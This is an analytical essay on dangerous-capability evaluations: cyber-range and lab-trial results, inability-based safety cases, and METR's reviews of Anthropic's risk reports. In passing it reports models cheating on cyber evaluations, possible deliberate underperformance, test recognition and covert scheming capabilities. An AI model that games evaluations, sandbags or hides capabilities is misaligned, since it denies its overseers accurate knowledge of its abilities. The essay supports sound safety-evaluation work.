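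Ordinary unreliability can produce this gap even in a model that plans well. If a scenario needed a dozen techniques and the model succeeded at each 90% of the time, independently, it would complete 28% of its attempts, which is about what GPT-5.6 Sol managed. That kind of gap closes as the model becomes more reliable at each technique. GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because it no longer fails any isolated attempt in the first two groups but still fails 41% of its attempts at full scenarios. Either it has trouble combining the techniques, or the scenarios require harder versions of them, or it fails because of its mediocre record at avoiding detection.

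The improvement is very unlikely to have come from avoiding detection, because the three models score almost the same on that skill. An evaluator who tracked only that skill would have seen no progress while the success rate on whole scenarios rose from zero to more than half.

Models that score equally on the parts can also differ on the whole task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the simulated corporate network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5 on the network, though Sonnet 4.5 was not a leading cyber model even at release. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it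 has only a few such simulations. It also warns that the point where a model stalls does not show whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

Evaluators could separate these explanations by supplying one kind of help at a time during a full run. They might give the agent a correct plan in some runs, an accurate record of what it has done in others, and a working exploit for the step where it stalls in a third set. If only the plan raises the completion rate, planning was probably the obstacle. The rescue message that Shao and colleagues sent to their agents worked this way, though their second study suggests that the answer may not hold for the next model.

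### Two simulated intrusions

AISI's tests show how large the gap can be and how it can change. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level isolated tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. On the 32-step corporate network, it completed three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. A reader could not have predicted either figure from the 73% alone, since GPT-5.2-Codex had a score of 80% but completed no runs on Irregular's scenarios.

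OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next, with almost the same profile. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and completed the network in two of ten attempts. The same comparison gives Mythos Preview a score of 68.6% instead of 73%, perhaps because AISI had changed the set of tasks. In May, AISI reported three completions in ten for GPT-5.5 instead of two. These differences are small, but they show that even a single model's score depends on when and how it was measured.

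By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the network in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions had the same success rate, the newer one would finish at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time.

AISI's second simulation, a seven-step industrial attack called Cooling Tower, gives stronger evidence. Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office-network part, as had GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The newer version of Mythos Preview then finished three of ten attempts. If the earlier version already had the industrial skills, removing one ordinary weakness was enough to take the model from never finishing to sometimes finishing.

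Three successes in ten attempts prove that this version can complete this simulation, though they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that it could not. After a success on the whole task, evaluators also don't need a theory about which skills are necessary, because the agent managed without any skills it lacks.

In the most recent of these results, CAISI (2026), the American government's counterpart to AISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, jointly with AISI in July. In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, running code of its own choice, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the corporate network, Kimi K3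 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the network in one of ten attempts. Completing the network evidently does not require browser exploits, so an evaluator who had considered them necessary for taking over a company's network would have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3 could not do it.

### Is a completed simulation the whole task?

Even an end-to-end run in a simulation leaves out parts of the real task. On AISI's two ranges (its name for these simulated networks), the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. CAISI adds that the corporate network intentionally contains a workable attack path. AISI therefore limited its claim in April to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems, and left open whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

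The missing defenders matter because avoiding detection is the skill on which Irregular's three models barely improved. A model could finish AISI's range reliably and still fail against a company that watches its network. But predicting failure from this one skill would also be an inference from a part to the whole, with the same weaknesses. The attacker might finish before anyone reacts, or choose a company that does not watch its network.

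Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, gives the model a security objective on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any in the hardest tier. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every attempt at the isolated, well-defined tasks of finding and exploiting flaws, but it did much worse on these challenges, where it could not know that a solution existed. Its lower score is still not reassuring, because it found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

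Cheating can also make a pass misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Designing a plasmid

A model can retrieve the pieces of a DNA design and still fail to assemble them correctly. A plasmid is a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Designing one on a computer means identifying the right pieces, retrieving their sequences from databases, assembling them, and writing the result to a file. In its 2025 trends report, AISI found that models could retrieve the sequences even when the instructions didn't name them or say where to find them. But the models struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they put the sequences together in the wrong order.

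A retrieval test cannot detect that weakness, because it ends as soon as the model has the pieces. A second test, in which the model was given the pieces and had to put them in the right order, would have detected it. The weakness looks more like an untested part than a general inability to combine parts, and evaluators who find a gap between parts and whole should first check whether they left a part untested. AISI's findings covered models released up to October 2025, so they provide little evidence about what models can do now.

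### A laboratory trial

When the risk is that a model will help a person, evaluators have to ask whether help with the steps leads to success at the whole task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, with up to 39 four-hour sessions each, to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have internet access only, and 77 to have internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

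The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues also divided the work after the introductory task into 22 steps, however, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Their statistical model gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). The AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

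The trial was too small to show that help with the parts does not carry over to the whole. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only five people in the internet group did, so at least 13 of the 77 people with AI (17%) would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, claims only "some confidence that there was not a large effect", which seems right if a 2.5-fold increase does not count as large.

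The trial also did not quite test the whole process. Hong and colleagues point out that participants completed the tasks separately rather than as one workflow, and that the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. For the virus task, for instance, participants received some ingredients ready-made. Completing all three core tasks therefore meant passing three component tests, and a joined workflow would presumably have been harder for both groups.

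The benefit of AI is much clearer on written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. Hong and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because experts write most benchmark questions, in technical language, while a novice at the bench may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In their study, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A model that passed every written test might still not enable a novice to complete the lab work, because the novice has to carry out its advice.

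Better training in using the models could narrow this gap without changing the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone is probably not enough.

### How much should a pass change an evaluator's mind?

A pass usually changes the picture less than a failure. Suppose evaluators initially give a model a 20% chance of being able to do the whole task. Suppose also that a model with this ability would pass all the component tests 95% of the time, and that a model without it would still pass them 60% of the time. If the model fails any of them, the probability that it can do the whole falls to

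(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%.

If it passes them all, the probability rises only to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%.

If the tests measure necessary skills, failing one is informative because capable models rarely fail, but passing them all is weak evidence that a model can do the whole task because many incapable models also pass. That evidence gets weaker as models improve, since more of those that cannot do the whole task will pass every part. AISI's longest isolated tasks are close to the point where a pass provides little evidence. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight token limit, so these tasks can no longer measure how close it is to completing anything longer.

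For a developer who had relied on an inability argument, the passes matter more than the rise from 20% to 28% suggests. Before the tests, a result that lowered the probability to 3% was still possible. Now only a test of the whole task, or of a necessary skill that the earlier tests missed, could provide that evidence of inability.

### How long does a result last?

AISI published its two results on Cooling Tower about a month apart. The April result was out of date by May, although the model still had the same name. AISI concludes that later versions of one model can change the assessment of its abilities as much as a new release.

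Scores on Irregular's scenarios also rose, over a longer period. GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of them. By June 2026 the best of nine models, Claude Mythos 5, averaged a 36.7% success rate, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 59%. Earlier models had gained little from larger token budgets. AISI explains that many of them levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Separate tests leave out these abilities, and improving them can raise performance on many whole tasks at once.

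The trend in the length of tasks that models can complete gives a rough idea of how long a margin of safety might last. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, if a model can only just manage ten-hour tasks, a successor would manage twenty-hour tasks in less than five months. The trend also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that it is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

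AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a new version has every skill that the old one had.

An end-to-end result therefore applies to one version of a model, tested on one date with a particular scaffold, token budget and starting position. Once a simulation exists, repeating the test is cheap. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run on its corporate network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten runs on a new version would cost around $850 at that price.

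The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, according to METR (2026), and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that evaluators can repeat on every model in between.

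## How are failed component tests used to argue that a model is safe to release?

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone could finish a trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues. It therefore relies on quicker tests of the parts, and needs an argument from their results to the claim that release is safe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, borrow the form of this argument from engineering. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already use them. The paper proposes that an AI developer show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an accepted limit, such as 0.1%, and that an outside evaluator, such as a regulator, judge whether it has done so.

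Developers can use an inability argument to justify releasing a model. In the strict form, they argue that the model could not cause the catastrophe in question in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This is simpler than the alternatives because it doesn't depend on any safeguard working. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers largely relied on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly, for the systems of the time.

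### What the developer has to establish

Clymer and colleagues list six premises. The table applies them to a developer who argues that the server agent is safe to release because it cannot do the month-long job.

| Premise | For the server agent |
|---|---|
| A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified the dangerous strategies | The red team has listed one strategy, which is to rent a server |
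| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies | An agent that cannot rent a server from a funded account cannot do the job that way |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them | The agent still fails after training on recordings of staff renting servers |
| Such training reliably brings out the model's ability | An agent with the skill would have shown it by now |
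| The inability will last for the period that the case covers | No update, user or new tool will change the result in the next three months |
| The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and AI systems | Nobody outside will think of the freelancer |

The premise that failing the proxy tasks rules out the strategies assumes that the strategies require the tested skills. This is trivially true for the server agent, since its strategy requires renting a server and the proxy task tests whether it can. But the premise applies only to strategies on the red team's list. To conclude that the agent cannot do the job at all, the developer also needs the last premise, that the red team has not missed a strategy that somebody else will find. Doubt about these two premises makes up the second term of the bound, the chance of another route, while the first term, the chance that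 the model has the skill after all, reflects doubt about the training and its results.

Clymer and colleagues expect the premise about the red team to be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy. Their example is that outsiders with more time will probably build better scaffolds than the testers did. The developer could argue that better scaffolds will make little difference, or promise to watch for them and reassess the model if they appear. This promise helps only if the developer can still act on it then.

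Training on the proxy tasks can similarly miss ways a model might succeed. Clymer and colleagues treat failure after training on human demonstrations as strong evidence that a model can't use the demonstrated strategies, but not that it can't use others. For example, an agent trained on a hundred recordings of people filling in sign-up forms has had no practice at hiring freelancers. Goemans and colleagues add that a model might be unable to learn the demonstrated method and still succeed with one the evaluators never thought of.

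Six premises also leave a good deal of room for error. If an evaluator is 95% sure of each one, the doubts could add up to 30% in the worst case. This is not a 30% chance of catastrophe, because a model that can cause harm may never do so. If all the premises together rule out the catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe) = P(some premise is false) × P(catastrophe | some premise is false).

With the first factor at 30%, the second would have to be below about 0.33% to meet the 0.1% limit. The inability argument provides no evidence about the second factor, which depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how often, and who would stop them. The developer has to find that evidence elsewhere or reduce the 30% by a factor of hundreds.

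Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review a *risk case* alongside each safety case, in effect putting the AI system on trial. This suits inability arguments because a single demonstrated workaround refutes the claim that a skill is necessary for the dangerous task, and a team assigned to find one will probably search harder than a team that hopes there are none.

### From an attack scenario to a test score

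Evaluators have more tests for cyber than for any other area, and the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is the most detailed published plan there for using failed component tests to argue that a model is safe to release. The template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and replaces it, step by step, with narrower claims that someone can check. Each step depends on a further claim that the narrower claims support the broader one.

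| Stage | Example | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model: an attacker, a type of attack and a target | The model does not help a person without technical training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | The developer has examined the right scenarios |
| Proxy tasks | With the model's help, such a person stays below an apprentice's score on capture-the-flag tests of finding and exploiting flaws | A score below this level means that the real attack is of no concern |
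| Evaluation | The score stayed below the threshold in each set-up | The set-ups were the right ones, and the evaluators brought out the model's full ability |

To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how untrained people and apprentices score with only an internet search. Otherwise they cannot tell how much difference the model makes. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this in experiments but concede that volunteers may differ from real attackers in motivation and practical constraints. They also want fully automated tests, because an attacker with some skill could build an agent around the model that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with it.

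The template by Goemans and colleagues includes a side-claim that the proxy tasks are adequate, which holds if failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the scenario is of no concern. One suite tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them, and the quoted phrase can be read in two ways. If a low score on one suite is enough, the argument assumes that both skills are necessary for the attack. If the model must score low on both, the argument assumes only that every route to the attack uses at least one of the skills, which is a weaker and safer assumption. A model that is poor at finding flaws but good at exploiting them could still be used on a flaw that somebody else has already published, so releasing it because of a low score on the first suite alone would be a mistake. A developer who uses the template should state which reading it relies on.

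A claim that a skill is necessary is easier to defend when the scenario is narrow. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password may need neither skill, but Goemans and colleagues treat deceptive e-mails as a separate type of attack with its own scenario, so by definition the trick is not a workaround within the first scenario. The developer still has to show that its list of scenarios includes the trick and every other attack that matters.

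Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail, which they call *defeaters*. A developer's list of scenarios may omit attack methods that governments keep secret. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. Scores on separate suites may not show what a model can do when it combines the skills. Hostile states may have better training data than the evaluators, such as private collections of software flaws, and may therefore bring out more of the model's ability. The template partly addresses some of these defeaters, for example through outside review of the chosen tasks or a threshold low enough to leave a margin. It leaves others open, and Goemans and colleagues say that a full safety case would have to answer them.

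Naming a defeater does not reduce the risk, but it helps readers see where to challenge the argument. The template also makes assumptions without any evidence. One is that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons why a test might understate a model's ability. Runs that never reach the skill under test, like those in the study by Shao and colleagues, are not clearly examples of either.

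### Does failing the easiest attack rule out the harder ones?

No developer can test every scenario, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the easiest ones, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities to cause harm. If the model cannot enable even these, they consider other areas of high concern unlikely. The argument relies heavily on this assumption, because it treats the model's failure on a few tests as evidence about all the untested scenarios.

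Failing to enable an easier attack is stronger evidence that a model can't enable a harder one when more of the models that could enable the harder attack could also enable the easier one. The same was true of the paired problems in ConsisEval. Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model could enable the easier attack and a 10% chance that it could enable the harder one. If 95% of models capable of the harder attack are also capable of the easier one, ruling out the easier attack lowers the 10% to 0.7%. If only 60% are, the 10% falls only to 5.7%. The assumption that a model incapable of the easier attack is also incapable of the harder one is therefore sound when the harder attack contains the easier one, but much less sound when people simply find one harder than the other.

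Attack scenarios often differ in that second way. People's sense of difficulty is an unreliable guide to what is difficult for models, as Malek and colleagues found with their logic puzzles. Attackers also differ in the help they need. A novice needs help with nearly every step and may not know what to ask, while an expert may need help with only one. A model that is no use to the novices in the easiest scenarios could therefore still help an expert with that one step.

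The number of untested scenarios adds to the problem. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, and arrive at 560 possible cyber scenarios before they discard the implausible ones. Suppose that, after a model has failed the easiest tests, each of the 560 still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being within its reach. If the scenarios all depend on one missing ability, the chance that at least one is within reach is still about 0.1%. If they are independent, it is

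1 − 0.999⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 43%.

Most of the 560 would do little harm or would never happen, and many share the same basic skills, so the true figure for serious attacks should be much closer to the low end. But a developer needs some evidence that the scenarios depend on the same skills, for instance that past models which failed the easy scenarios also failed a sample of hard ones. Testing a few randomly chosen harder scenarios would provide this evidence without much extra work.

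### Attacks that nobody has seen before

The template divides all cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which do not. It relies on failed tests only for conventional attacks. Nobody can write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks Goemans and colleagues instead ask for monitoring of how people use the model and of the wider threat, a commitment to revise the safety case if something new appears, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

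For novel attacks, the developer argues that it would notice in time and respond, rather than that the model is unable to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues give two defeaters for this argument: the harm may arrive faster than anyone can react, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

The plan also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because people will have copied the weights. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it based the decision partly on the poor cyber scores of versions it had trained to do harm. That argument now holds only if the model remains incapable for as long as people keep the weights, even when they use scaffolds and training methods developed after the tests.

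### Putting a probability on each step

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI estimate how much harm to expect from a model, rather than claiming that it cannot do something. They model an attack as a sequence of steps and multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They estimate these values first for a world without AI, then for attackers who have a model with a given level of ability.

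Suppose 50 groups each make ten attempts a year at a certain attack, which has three steps with success probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%. One attempt in a hundred succeeds. At $2 million per success, the expected damage is

50 × 10 × 0.01 × $2 million = $10 million a year.

If the groups had a model that was no better than they are at any of the three steps but did the routine work, so that each group made 40 attempts instead of ten, the expected damage would rise to $40 million. An inability argument would not account for this increase, because the model would still fail every test of a difficult skill. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for research on how AI could make attacks more frequent or larger, as well as more sophisticated.

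Murray and colleagues use expert estimates to connect test results to the steps of an attack. They order the tasks in a benchmark from easiest to hardest and ask, for about five of them, how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, low and high values, and a level of confidence. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and a computer simulation combines the revised estimates into a range for the total harm. A failed test places the model at a lower level of ability, where the attacker's estimated chance of success is still always above zero.

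Expert judgement can include routes that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network draws on a general sense of how often such hackers succeed by any route. A modeller who splits the question into smaller ones has to name particular paths and will inevitably miss others. If evaluators ask for the chance that the server agent has a working server by the end of the week, an expert who has seen people borrow servers may answer 30%. If they ask only about each step of the sign-up process, they may end up with an estimate of zero.

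The same freedom hides disagreement, because two experts who both answer 30% may have different routes in mind, and one of those routes may not exist. Murray and colleagues warn that combining such answers may produce a result that doesn't describe any coherent attack. The experts' ranges also reflect only their uncertainty about values within the model, and don't allow for scenarios the model omits. The fault-tree experiment with car mechanics gives reason to doubt that experience alone corrects for such omissions.

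Two of the method's simplifications matter especially here. First, the researchers avoid steps whose outcome would change the attack's path. Each scenario therefore follows roughly one route, and a workaround counts only if it has its own scenario or an expert allows for it without saying so. Second, they assume that a model which solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones. This assumption keeps the questions manageable, but the results on easy and hard problems show that it is only roughly true.

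Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasoning for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and spotting deliberately falsified numbers is easier than confirming that the rest are right.

Goemans and colleagues declined to use a numerical limit on risk because they thought it would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet deliver. Murray and colleagues reply, in effect, that words such as "significantly" are worse because no outcome can prove them wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage will look mistaken if the rise doesn't happen.

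### When the hardest tests become too easy

Inability arguments depend on tests that models fail, and developers are running short of them. This shortage developed within a single year in Anthropic's published assessments of the risk that a model automates research and development, in AI or another field, with catastrophic results.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also treated full automation of research as necessary for the harm, but METR objected that AI could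 speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, and that this too could contribute to a catastrophe.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Many people using a model for months will try a much wider range of approaches than any red team can. But a developer gets this evidence only by releasing the model, so it can support a decision to keep the model available but not the initial decision to release it.

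Anthropic responded by preparing changes to its report. METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that the argument was inadequate.

By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks, which it had run to get such a limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, because it seemed to be roughly on the existing trend, sometimes misread subtle instructions, and had chosen poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Anthropic had also supplied a little supporting information. This is a reasonable judgement about the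 model's probable limits, but it is no longer an argument from failed tests of necessary skills, because a model that only occasionally misreads instructions reads them correctly most of the time.

In its next assessment, in August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning that models now scored too close to the maximum for the results to show a limit on what they could do. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since February, so the two ratings may not be based on the same standard.

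In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold should lie well below the point of catastrophe. But if a developer cannot tell which side of the early threshold a model is on, it can no longer use failed tests to measure its safety margin. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

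### One claim of inability among eight

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. This part of the argument consists of eight numbered claims. The first, an inability claim, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic could limit the harm. The seventh is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which corresponds to the premise that the red team has not missed a strategy. This claim takes up about two of the report's 186 pages, while the first takes up about nine.

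The claim about covert capabilities becomes harder to defend with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Each of these, if true, would undermine a premise on Clymer and colleagues' list.

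Google DeepMind has published an inability argument about a related danger, in which a model secretly works against its developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model without one of the supposedly necessary skills could still cause harm if its surroundings made up for the missing skill. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues re-examined the safety case in August in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They judged it unsound and expect that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

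### Who can check the argument?

Outside reviewers can correct a developer's argument only as far as they can see the evidence. The October misalignment review used only Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

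Even when evaluators get more access, readers may still be unable to check much of the evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a real concern, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader might have noticed a route or an explanation that METR had missed.
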